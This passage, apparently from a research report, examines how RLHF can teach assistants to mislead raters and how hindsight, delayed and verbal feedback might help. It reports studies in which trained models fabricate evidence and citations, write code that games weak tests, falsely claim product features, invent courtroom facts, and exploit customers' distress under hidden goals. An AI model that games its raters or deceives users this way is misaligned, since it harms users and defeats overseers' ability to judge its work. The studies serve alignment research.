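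One remedy is to model what raters believe about the things they can't see. Training with such a model found the best policy in three of four small tests, once by luck according to the researchers, while standard training never did. But this method requires knowing each rater's beliefs, and even then the ratings may not be enough to identify what the rater wants. A simpler remedy is to show raters more, for instance by giving some of them the full record at extra cost.

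### Human raters under a time limit

A rater can have all the evidence and still lack the time to read it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. Then 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer with the story in front of them, and 10 computing and engineering students had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

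The story model was trained in two separate runs, one with a reward model built for the task and one with a general reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes. The program model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because the students had mostly relied on simple tests in a pilot study.

| | Stories, task reward | Stories, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in answers that raters approved | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
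| Raters' verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that raters approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Accuracy barely improved in any of the three. Raters spent at least as much time on the trained models' answers, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. Both story models made up evidence, but the trained one's was more convincing and included false quotations with statistics. The trained program model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code, and its faulty programs could pass all of the few tests the students wrote.

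Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later examined the study's code and found that its training was far from ordinary, although the study had become a well-known example of ordinary training teaching a model to mislead people. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the software cut the model's input to roughly a tenth of that. By GPT-4o's estimate, this made 86% to 88% of the questions impossible to answer with certainty. The reward model received none of the story, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right.

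Chandna and colleagues repeated the run with the general reward model, but they used a newer model, Llama 3.1, and gave the full story to both Llama 3.1 and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. When they used Llama 3.1 with the story cut as before, accuracy stayed near chance.

They did not repeat the human study or the run with the task-specific reward. They explored the programming task only briefly, and about a third of its problems had also been cut short. Wen's team replied that the limits were intentional, because real raters can't check long documents either. That is true of some raters, but the original paper didn't mention the cuts, and a model can't learn the right answer without access to the story. The human results still show that people approved more wrong answers from the trained models. But this is evidence about training in which neither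 the model nor its grader can find the right answer, which is close to the situation Lang and colleagues describe, rather than about RLHF in general.

Carroll co-wrote this critique and also co-led the simulated-user study. He and his co-authors still think that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that Wen's experiment shows how strong that incentive is in standard training on annotators' judgements. They regard user feedback as a separate case.

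### Evidence from newer models

Invented citations are a common error that raters rarely check for. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, compared open models at different stages of training on 900 questions about law, science and medicine. Later training raised the rate of fabricated citations from 4.8% to 56.7%. A simple preference model, given only surface features of the citations and no information about whether the sources existed, favoured the later-trained models' answers 86% of the time because they cited more. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is a possible but unproven cause. The models may instead have become better at following instructions, including requests for sources they couldn't accurately provide.

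Experiments that change the reward give more direct evidence. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with the top satisfaction rating to more than 80%, but in a shopping test it also increased unverified claims and *paltering* (misleading people with true statements). In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou trained two 8-billion-parameter models on the choices of simulated customers, voters and social media users. Harmful content increased in nine of ten comparisons, though often from a low level. Misrepresentation in one model's sales pitches rose from 0.9% to at most 1.4%, and disinformation in the other's social media posts fell. Real people preferred the trained model's product descriptions 56% of the time, so what it learned from simulated customers carried over to real ones to some extent.

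Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, rewarded models for changing a listener's mind. Two small Qwen3 models played prosecutors in historical London trials, with a fixed list of evidence and a larger model as the juror. After 100 training steps against a sceptical juror, the prosecutors went from about one invented claim per trial to more than six. The training rewarded persuasion rather than approval, but it had the same flaw as training on thumbs-up ratings, because an invented fact counted as much as a real one if the listener believed it.

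Some of these inventions may not have been lies in the usual sense, because later versions of the models were worse at recognising invented claims as false when the researchers asked about them. Training a model to detect fabrication didn't reliably make it more honest. The best results came from combining instructions on acceptable tactics, a few honest examples and a penalty for misleading ones. With this combination, the small models balanced persuasiveness and honesty about as well as GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. However, the penalty depended on a judge that could check every claim against the list of evidence, and most conversations have no such list.

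Current models can also pick out vulnerable people without any special training. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, gave 15 models the role of a company's chat assistant, with a hidden instruction to promote an option they wouldn't otherwise recommend. In one case, an airline customer short of money had to choose between a \$420 refund and a \$150 voucher. The assistant recommended the voucher and gave the customer's tight budget as the reason. Twelve of the models used customers' distress or money problems in this way. GPT-6.1-sol promoted the hidden goal in at most 2.1% of replies, which shows that a capable model doesn't have to behave like this.

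This test shows that many models need only one sentence about a customer's situation to adapt their pressure to it, which is the skill Llama needed to target 2% of users. It doesn't show that ratings taught the models to exploit anyone, because they were following instructions, and it doesn't measure how many customers would give in. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), a Google DeepMind project with 10,101 participants, measured manipulative tactics separately from their effects on people. Jiang and colleagues cite its finding that how often a model uses such tactics doesn't reliably predict how well they work.

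In an experiment by Sabour and colleagues, people took advice from GPT-4o while it pursued a hidden goal. Their odds of choosing the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the model as helpful.

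## Asking later: feedback after the outcome is known

Someone who rates advice right after reading it has to guess how it will turn out. If Ana gives a thumbs-up to the message demanding her money by Friday, she is partly predicting that her brother will pay. The assistant influenced that prediction when it told her she had every right to speak up. Training on her rating therefore rewards the assistant for raising her hopes, whether or not the advice works. *Hindsight feedback*, which a rater gives after seeing what the advice led to, replaces part of the guess with an observation.

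In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a training method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation. Exposing real people to the results of bad advice would be slow and ethically doubtful, so the method simulates the results and shows them to the rater before asking for a judgement. A rater may see everything the assistant did and still misjudge what will happen next, and the method addresses this problem rather than the hidden error messages that Lang and colleagues studied.

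### Foresight and hindsight value

Liang and colleagues define a user's *utility* as the sum of what the user gains and loses after the conversation, with later gains and losses counting for somewhat less. They then distinguish two estimates of it:

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}\,[U(s)] \qquad\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\,[U(s)]$$

Here $s$ is the state of the world when the conversation ends, such as which features a television really has. $U(s)$ is the utility the user can expect in that state, given what they will do next. *Foresight value* averages $U(s)$ over $b$, the user's beliefs, which the conversation has changed. *Hindsight value* averages it over $P$, the probabilities that a *world model*, which predicts consequences, assigns to states. If the world model isn't given the conversation, the assistant can't influence $P$, so it can raise the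 hindsight value only by leading the user to a better decision.

Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and buying a set is worth 1 if it has 8K and −1 if it doesn't. A glowing description leaves the shopper 90% sure that a set has 8K, so the foresight value of buying it is 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8. If the set lacks 8K, an accurate world model gives a hindsight value of −1.

### The simulated shop

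The main experiment used a shop like this. The chatbot had access to the prices and eight features of three products, and the customer had to ask about them. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and served as the world model. The simulated customer visited two shops, decided what to buy, if anything, and then picked the shop with the better service. It made this choice either straight away (immediate feedback) or after learning how the purchase had turned out (hindsight feedback).

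The researchers scored the customer's true utility separately. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that didn't meet the customer's requirement scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. In one test, the two TVs with 8K resolution cost \$1,438 and \$1,860, so buying the cheaper one would score 1 and buying the more expensive one would score 0.77. A chatbot trained on immediate feedback recommended a \$1,010 TV and claimed it had 8K resolution, although the TV's specifications didn't list a resolution. The customer bought it. A chatbot trained on hindsight feedback recommended the \$1,438 TV.

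As training on immediate feedback went on, satisfaction rose while true utility fell below zero. With hindsight feedback, both rose. The final results for Llama-2-7B were:

| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Reinforcement learning | Hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
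| DPO | Hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

An average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something that failed to meet their requirement, because no purchase can score below −1. On average, customers would have done better to leave the shop without buying anything. Hindsight feedback raised the average to 0.18, which is still far below the maximum of 1. These customers learned only part of the outcome. When the researchers revealed all of it, satisfaction and utility matched more closely.

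The pattern also appeared in restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. Training in the shop slightly changed scores on a general test of how far a model's answers shift with the user's stated preferences, where lower is better. Llama-3-8B scored 0.685 before training, 0.700 after training on immediate feedback and 0.667 after training on hindsight feedback.

Liang and colleagues gave 200 people a product requirement and had each shop with one of two chatbots. Participants rated the service after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again on the same five-point scale. Buyers could also return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

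| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost the same for a chatbot that misled people and one that served them fairly well. For the misleading chatbot, these ratings had no significant correlation with true utility.

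The study took about five minutes, nobody spent their own money, and the researchers told buyers exactly what was wrong with their purchase. It shows that people revise their ratings when they are clearly told the outcome, but they may not notice a bad outcome in their own lives. Participants who bought nothing learned nothing more, so a chatbot that wrongly told a customer that no product was suitable could avoid a bad rating even in hindsight.

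### How far ahead to look

The paper also proves that hindsight feedback gets closer to ideal feedback as the rater sees further ahead. The theorem compares a rater who has seen $N$ steps after the conversation with one who has seen everything that will ever follow. Both choose between conversations according to the Bradley-Terry formula. The reward gap the first rater perceives can differ from the full gap by at most

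$$\frac{\gamma^{\,N+1}\,(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the best and worst rewards possible in one step, and $\gamma$ is how much each step counts relative to the one before. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the rewards range from 0 to 1, the limit on the error is 9 with no hindsight, 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50.

But if $\gamma$ is 0.99, the limit after 50 steps is still about 60. So a short wait is enough only if late consequences matter much less than early ones. That is plausible for a television, where a missing feature shows up on the first evening, but not for a message that could end Ana's relationship with her brother. The theorem also assumes that raters correctly judge what they have seen, so it doesn't cover a rater who still believes a harmful answer.

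### When the world model is wrong

Liang and colleagues argue that the world model doesn't have to be accurate. If its mistakes don't depend on what the assistant tells the user, the assistant gains nothing by distorting the user's expectations. They tested this by replacing the 70-billion-parameter world model with the chatbot's own 7-billion-parameter model. After reinforcement learning, true utility was 0.12 with the smaller model and 0.18 with the larger one, both far better than −0.71.

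Independence removes the incentive to deceive the rater about outcomes, but it doesn't make the simulated outcomes right. Suppose exercise relieves one kind of back pain for 50% of people and a supplement does so for 20%, but the world model predicts 60% for the supplement. Training will teach the assistant to recommend the supplement, although the assistant never influenced the world model. An error that shifted both predictions equally would do no harm because the comparison would stay the same, but one that favours either choice will steer users toward that choice, and will do so more reliably under stronger optimisation.

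The shop hardly tests this risk, because a product table shows whether a television has 8K, but no table can show how Ana's brother will react to a message. If the assistant also serves as its own world model, any misconception it has about people will affect both its advice and the predicted result. Raters judge the conversation as well as the outcome, so the assistant can still get some reward for being charming.

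### Waiting for the real outcome

A company can avoid simulation by asking users later or observing what they do. These measures capture different things, and training could raise any of them without helping anyone.

| Measure | What it captures | How training could raise it without benefit |
|---|---|---|
| A follow-up question after days or weeks | The user's later view, including results they have noticed | Suggest easy steps that feel like progress |
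| Regret, such as a returned product or a reversed decision | Mistakes the user recognises and can undo | Discourage any action, or help the user to justify a bad one |
| Retention, meaning whether the user comes back | Whether the assistant seems worth using, or is hard to give up | Encourage dependence, or leave problems half solved |
| A measured outcome, such as a repaid loan or code that still runs | What happened | Improve what the measure counts and neglect the rest |

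A follow-up question comes closest to capturing the user's later, informed view, but only if the user has learned more by then. Ana won't have if her brother never mentions that he lost his job. The users for whom the advice turned out worst may also be the least likely to reply.

Regret is a clearer sign of trouble than a low rating, since returning a product takes effort. But an assistant can keep its regret rate low by recommending nothing. Retention can understate how much an assistant helped, since a person who solved a problem for good has less reason to come back than one who needs daily reassurance.

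Measured outcomes depend least on the user's opinion, but they often still rely on the user's cooperation. In the seven-week trial of a nutrition chatbot described in *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025), participants logged their meals every day, and the researchers reminded them when entries were missing. A chatbot rewarded for healthier logs could succeed by making people reluctant to record a dessert.

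### Assigning credit

Late feedback also makes it hard to work out which earlier action produced a later result, a problem called *credit assignment*. A thumbs-up applies to one answer, but a satisfaction survey at the end of the month may reflect 200 answers, along with everything else that happened to the person. If a developer gives all 200 answers the same score, training will reinforce the harmful ones in a good month and discourage the helpful ones in a bad month. These errors average out only over a very large number of users.

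Asking about a particular conversation ties the feedback to a specific answer, but the user then has to work out what caused the outcome. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) shows how badly users can misjudge this. In the experiment, 2,302 British adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, most of them about a problem with health, work or relationships, and the rest about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, people who had followed the advice rated its value about a point higher on a five-point scale than people who had not, and their wellbeing had also improved more.

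The differences were at least as large among people who had talked about hobbies, so they don't show that the advice on personal problems worked. Following almost any suggestion may lift people's spirits, or people who are ready to make changes may both follow advice and feel better. Without the comparison group, a developer could easily have rewarded the advice for an improvement it may not have caused.

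If a company randomly assigns users to two versions of a model and compares the groups six months later, it can attribute the difference in outcomes to the version. The comparison shows which version to keep, but not which of a model's answers to make more likely. The company will also probably have replaced both versions by then.

### Predicting a late outcome from early measures

Online businesses shorten the wait with a *surrogate index*, a prediction of a late outcome from several early measures. In the notation of *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026), leaving out one variable, it is

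$$\mu(S, X) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid S, X\,]$$

where $Y$ is the late outcome, $S$ the early measures and $X$ what the company knew about the user beforehand. The company estimates $\mu$ from past users whose late outcomes it has already seen. It then runs a short experiment, calculates $\mu$ for every participant and compares the averages.

For example, suppose that 80% of past users who reported after a week that their problem was solved thought six months later that the assistant had served them well, compared with 40% of the others. If a new version raises the share who report a solved problem from 50% to 60%, the company can predict within a week that the share of satisfied users after six months will rise from 60% to 64%.

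The estimate is correct under three assumptions:

- The company assigned users to the versions at random, or accounted for any differences between the groups.
- The new version affects the late outcome only through the early measures.
- The early measures predict the late outcome as well in the experiment as they did among past users.

A flattering assistant could violate the last two assumptions. It might solve as many problems as before while damaging users' friendships, which the one-week question doesn't cover. It might also convince people that an unsolved problem is solved, so that their one-week answers no longer predict what they used to. A surrogate index is also a proxy, and training against it could weaken the link to long-term outcomes that made it useful.

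Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, call the same danger "metric gaming". A platform may find that people who are active after 7 days tend to be active after 60, and then send everyone a notification every 7 days. Activity on day 7 will rise, but the past link to day 60 no longer applies. The paper summarises a workshop of 26 experts, mostly from online platforms, who generally preferred simple indices that managers can understand, ideally learned from past experiments. Patterns among ordinary users can mislead, for instance because people with more free time are more active both early and late. In a 21-month experiment at the music service Pandora, estimates based on such patterns were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign.

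The largest direct check of short tests in these sources comes from Netflix. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions from the first 14 days of 200 A/B tests with the results after 63 days. It reported that the two led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. The paper's other figures imply at most about 93%, because 21% of the 63-day results were statistically significant and only 13.5% of the predictions were. Launching changes based on the predictions would have included 65% of the changes that proved beneficial, and 79% of the launched changes would have been beneficial. No change favoured by the predictions turned out to be significantly harmful.

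This is encouraging for quick decisions, but the prediction was an easy one. The index predicted a measure from earlier values of the same measure, and the first 14 days were part of the 63-day average. An assistant developer would have to predict something like a repaired friendship from thumbs ratings and message counts. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports a harder test, which used early data to predict revenue over 18 months. The estimates closely matched actual revenue, whereas choosing whom to target by maximising the first months' revenue did not detectably beat existing practice. How a company combines early signals can therefore matter as much as which signals it collects.

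### What recommender systems learned

Social networks and video sites faced the conflict between immediate and lasting appeal years before AI assistants did. The experts in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop agreed that the results of short and long experiments usually agree in direction. However, they knew of few systematic public studies, and long experiments are rare because they are expensive. They also said that reversals are more common in some areas, including content quality.

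At YouTube, for example, engineers made "trashy" and tabloid-style videos less prominent. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above that of the comparison group. For a random group of users, Facebook switched off the parts of its ranking that held back clickbait and low-quality pages full of advertising. These users were more active on most measures after a month, but less active after two years.

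Flattery may work like clickbait, attracting people at first and disappointing them later. If so, a seven-day A/B test like the one Meta ran on its AI characters would end long before the disappointment showed. This is only an analogy, and some users may never tire of flattery. The reversals were also in how much people used a platform, so even the longest of these experiments didn't measure whether people were better off.

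Platforms can also ask people whether their time was well spent. *Non-engagement signals* are measures other than clicks, viewing time and the like, including satisfaction surveys and judgements of quality. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), which came out of another industry workshop, concludes that these signals could benefit platforms and society much more than they do now. It lists the amount and quality of the data among the obstacles. Few people answer surveys, so a platform that wants to rank everything by satisfaction has to train a model to predict the answers, and that model can make the same errors as a classifier that predicts hearts.

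### Trials that last for weeks

Several research teams have followed users of AI assistants for weeks. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, looked most closely at how approval changes over time. They adjusted the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B to create five versions, from cold and formal to warm and eager for friendship. About 2,000 British adults each talked to one version every weekday for four weeks.

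At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people had grown to like the cold versions more. They never rated the warm versions as significantly more helpful. Kirk and colleagues conclude that early ratings, which companies typically train on, overstate how much people will like this kind of warmth later. Asking again after a few weeks would correct part of that error, even without tracking what happened in users' lives.

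Attachment moved in the opposite direction. People who had used the warm versions were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and that sadness grew over the month. Among all participants, 23% came to want the AI more while liking it less. The researchers estimated that the warm versions produced one more such case for every 23 people than the cold versions did. Neither kind had a measurable effect on emotional or social health. Rewarding retention might therefore reinforce attachment that brings people back without benefiting them.

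The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues suggests that repeated ratings of an assistant can miss its effects on users' lives. Across 12 conversations, people kept rating the sycophantic version as more helpful than the neutral one. They also felt better afterwards and were more inclined to act on its advice. Yet they were less satisfied with their social lives, by 0.19 points on a seven-point scale, although they spent no less time with other people and their general mood was no worse. The difference is small, and the researchers had listed this measure as exploratory, but a company that asked only about the assistant would have missed it and preferred the sycophantic version.

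*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI, raises a similar doubt about time spent. In the study, 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those who used it longer ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers accounted for how they had started. The researchers assigned people to text or voice and to different topics, but not to different amounts of use, so loneliness may have led people to talk longer. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT changed anyone's loneliness overall. Even with these limits, it shows that longer use can't serve as a sign of benefit.

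Luettgau and colleagues asked people whether they had followed the advice they were given. About 76% of those who discussed a personal problem said they had, compared with 60% of those who discussed hobbies. The rate stayed above 60% even for high-stakes advice. People are still somewhat critical of advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which they seldom adopted moral advice that an AI had justified badly. But whether people followed the advice would make a poor reward, because an exploratory analysis found that they were more likely to follow advice from conversations that contained more flattery.

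People felt slightly worse after discussing a problem than after discussing a hobby, but two to three weeks later the two groups' wellbeing was the same. A rating straight after the conversation might therefore undervalue a difficult but useful discussion, although the later measurement found no benefit in this case either. Everyone talked to a chatbot, so the study can't show how its advice compares with no advice. A single conversation may also be too little to change a general measure of wellbeing, even if it helped with the problem.

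### What companies have said about delayed feedback

Han and colleagues considered retention when they chose hearts as Meta's signal, but the reward was still an immediate reaction. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction but did not explain how it would measure it. It is unclear from these accounts whether either company, or any other developer, now trains an assistant on what users report days or weeks later.

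A company can learn from delayed feedback without solving credit assignment. It could keep a random group of users on an older version of its assistant for several months and ask that group and users of the current version the same questions about their lives. Sigerson and colleagues' experts agreed that even a few long experiments let a platform check whether its early measures predict later outcomes, and that nothing else can fully replace such experiments.

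## Feedback in words: comments, corrections and interviews

A survey months later may reveal that Ana regretted some advice, but a low score doesn't explain what was wrong with it. A thumbs-down has the same gap. Suppose the assistant advised Ana to apologise to her brother, and she tapped thumbs-down. Any of these reasons would fit:

| Ana's reason | What should change |
|---|---|
| Wrong: the assistant thought she was the one who owed money | The facts, and probably the advice |
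| Too long: her brother won't read four paragraphs on his phone | The length |
| Refused: it wouldn't draft the demand she had asked for | It should help, or explain the refusal better |
| Unkind: it sounded like a scolding | The tone |
| Right but unwelcome: she didn't want to apologise | Possibly nothing |

Some of these reasons call for opposite changes. The assistant should replace wrong advice but keep correct advice that the user didn't like. Ana wants a shorter answer, but the next user may tap thumbs-down because an answer left too much out. Training on the thumbs-down alone makes the whole answer less likely, including the parts Ana didn't mind, and doesn't show the assistant what to write instead.

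One sentence from Ana would show which reason applies. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) measures how much such a sentence helps a model improve its answer. The researchers took good answers to 500 hard questions, mostly about mathematics and programming, and had Gemini 3 Flash insert an error in each. In one case, it changed a command to delete inactive accounts so that it deleted every account. Two models then tried to improve the flawed answers, with different amounts of feedback.

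| Feedback | Errors fixed by Gemini 3 Flash | Errors fixed by Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 49% |
| The answer is wrong | 90% | 60% |
| What the problem is | 93% | 66% |
| How to fix it | 96% | 81% |

Feedback that said only "wrong", which is about what a thumbs-down conveys, gave the smaller model a third of the benefit of a full explanation. Some OpenAI testers were hardly more specific when they described the April 2025 update to GPT-4o as "slightly off". These results overstate the benefit of real users' feedback, because the model that planted each error also wrote the feedback, so it was always correct and to the point.

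### Where the words come from

Companies can get feedback in words from written comments, corrections during a chat, and interviews or diaries. A *written comment* is what a user types into a box next to an answer, usually after tapping thumbs up or thumbs down. It applies to a particular answer and can include a reason. But most people already skip the thumbs, and writing a comment takes more effort, so the people who comment are even less typical of users than those who only tap.

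A *correction* is a message the user sends to get a better answer, such as "I said size 9". Corrections are plentiful because they take the user no extra effort. But they miss some bad answers, because users who have given up or are happily following bad advice don't send corrections.

*Interviews* can cover months of use and events away from the screen, such as a quarrel that got worse, but they depend on what people remember. Keeping a daily *diary* relies less on memory but takes more effort, and people may need reminders, as participants in the nutrition-chatbot trial did.

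### Finding the feedback

To learn from corrections, a developer has to find them in ordinary conversation. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 109 conversations by hand and sorted the feedback into praise and four kinds of complaint: rephrasing the request, saying the answer was wrong, explaining how to correct it, and asking for something it had left out. More than half of users' later messages contained feedback, and little of it was praise.

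When GPT-4o-mini did the same job on whole conversations, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Newer models may do better, but some messages are ambiguous for any reader. *UPSHIFT* (2026), which treats users' follow-ups as indirect evidence of satisfaction, notes that a follow-up may move the task forward instead of revising the last answer. For example, "Now add a chart" could be a request for the next step or a correction to the last answer.

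A genuine correction may also apply to only one person. In an example from Don-Yehiya and colleagues, a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. That is useful for the user's next recipe, but a model that learned it as a general rule would give vegan recipes to everyone who asked for pasta. The team used Gemini 3 Flash to classify which complaints in real chats should apply to anyone asking the same question, and 48% did. A human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of its classifications.

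Praise needs checking too. Liu and colleagues found that requests followed by praise were slightly more toxic than average, partly because users praised models for going along with improper requests. Some of these users were *jailbreaking* (talking a model out of its safety rules) and used compliments as encouragement. A developer who reinforced every praised answer would also reinforce the improper ones.

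### Turning words into training

The simplest method is to have a model rewrite the answer. The model reads the request, the answer and the complaint, then writes a better answer. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the assistant to give that better answer to the original request. Liu and colleagues tested this method, and their results are now disputed.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, skip the rewriting. They show the model the user's next message and measure how much this changes the probability of each token in the answer it has already given. With $x$ for the conversation so far, $y_i$ for the $i$-th token of the answer, $y_{<i}$ for the tokens before it and $o$ for the user's next message, the training signal is

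$$A_i = \ln \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

Training makes a token more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose an assistant opens a work email with "Hey", and the user replies, "Rewrite in a formal, professional tone." If "Hey" had a 40% probability before the model read that reply and 4% afterwards, its signal $A_i$ is $\ln 0.1$, or −2.3. The probabilities of the words in the email's project update would barely change, so their signals would be near zero. A reward model gives one score per answer, whereas this signal can identify the words that caused the complaint. It also tends to be small when the user's next message is irrelevant. When the user followed the email request with "What is 27×4?", the signal was close to zero throughout.

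The team trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on about 50,000 follow-up messages from real conversations, selected because they contained feedback. Its score on a test of following exact instructions rose from 83.9% to 85.0%, and its score on a knowledge test rose from 62.5% to 63.3%. The gains are small, but both tests have checkable answers, so the gains don't come from responses that merely appeal to a judge. When the team trained the model on randomly chosen conversations instead, the instruction score still rose, to 84.5%, but performance on hard mathematics and coding questions fell slightly.

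The method cannot distinguish good complaints from bad ones. If Ana replies, "Stop lecturing me, he was in the wrong", the model will probably assign a lower probability to its sentence about the dinner given that reply, and training will discourage such sentences. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions, the method maximises the user's hidden reward, which here means the user's approval. They warn that users could steer a model toward evasive or misleading answers, and suggest adding principles to the prompt instructions for using the follow-up message.

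Developers can also turn recurring complaints into rules. If many users write that an assistant recommended a medicine without mentioning its risks, the developer can add "states the main risks" to a rubric, and an AI judge can score answers against it. The developer can leave out complaints that an answer was right but unwelcome. The wording of the rules still matters, since some of the rubrics that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested rewarded sycophancy although their stated aim was empathy or harmony.

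Anthropic took a similar approach in 2026, but used the failures it found to create training data for later models instead of a rubric. Its researchers examined how people seek personal guidance in a sample of about 639,000 conversations. In relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6, and the improvement extended to other topics. The two models may differ in other ways, so the new data may not account for the whole change.

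### The dispute over corrections

Liu and colleagues asked whether the content of a complaint helps, beyond the fact that someone complained. They collected requests from LMSYS, a set of chats from Chatbot Arena, and WildChat, whose users got free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their conversations. For each request that had drawn a complaint, GPT-4o-mini wrote one new answer after seeing only the request and another after also reading the original answer and the complaint. The team then trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, on one kind of answer or the other.

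In the tests, GPT-4 graded answers to 80 short questions written for MT-Bench and to 500 WildBench questions, which come from real users and are longer and more complex.

| Training data | MT-Bench: Vicuna | MT-Bench: Mistral | WildBench: Vicuna | WildBench: Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| LMSYS, answers from scratch | 6.53 | 5.87 | 28.7 | 49.0 |
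| LMSYS, answers using the complaint | 6.68 | 5.86 | 24.5 | 41.5 |
| WildChat, answers from scratch | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| WildChat, answers using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

On MT-Bench, using the complaint helped in three of the four comparisons. On WildBench it hurt in all four, and Vicuna ended up below its original score. Mistral still improved greatly because GPT-4o-mini's answers were much better than its own, but it improved more without the complaints. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already detailed, and that a model trained to guess what users want but haven't said may follow clear instructions less closely. They conclude that researchers can learn a lot about users from corrections, but that corrections are a noisy signal for training.

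Don-Yehiya and colleagues replied in September 2026 that the feedback works, but the usual way of measuring it hides the benefit. They used 1,000 complaints from real chats as well as the planted errors. Gemini 3 Flash resolved 89% of the problems when given the complaint and 70% without it. Qwen3-8B resolved 53% with the complaint and 26% without it.

They then showed pairs of revised answers to an AI judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, without the complaint. They looked only at pairs in which the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem and the other had not, so the right choice was clear. On real chats, the judge chose the fixed answer in 34% of Gemini's pairs and 54% of Qwen's. On planted errors it did so in 55% and 81%. (A tie counted as a miss, so 34% doesn't mean that the judge preferred the faulty answer the rest of the time.)

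The judge could recognise the errors, choosing the original answer over a copy with a planted error at least 97% of the time. It made more mistakes when the two answers also differed in other ways. Revisions made without feedback contained more changes of style, such as tidier formatting, and the judge tended to prefer those to a corrected fact. It also did worst on problems that the models couldn't fix on their own, which are the ones where a user's correction adds the most.

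This explains well a result from Liu and colleagues, who also used a reward model to compare the two kinds of rewritten answer directly. On the LMSYS data, the model preferred the answer that used the complaint 19% of the time when given only the original request, and 48% of the time when also given the complaint. With only the request, the model lacked information that the complaint contained about what the user wanted, so it couldn't credit the answer for providing it.

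This explanation fits the WildBench scores less well, because those answers responded to new questions, with no earlier complaint for the judge to miss. The two papers mostly study different effects. Don-Yehiya and colleagues show that a complaint helps a model repair the answer it was about, while Liu and colleagues tested whether training on such repairs helps with other people's questions. For example, a vegan recipe can be exactly what one user wanted but a bad example for training a model to answer others. The September study filtered out personal requests like that one, and the earlier study did not.

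The comparisons also differed. Liu and colleagues' rewriting model was given the weak original answer along with the complaint and may have copied some of that answer's faults, while the version from scratch was written without it. In the later study, both versions started from the same flawed answer, which better isolates the effect of the feedback.

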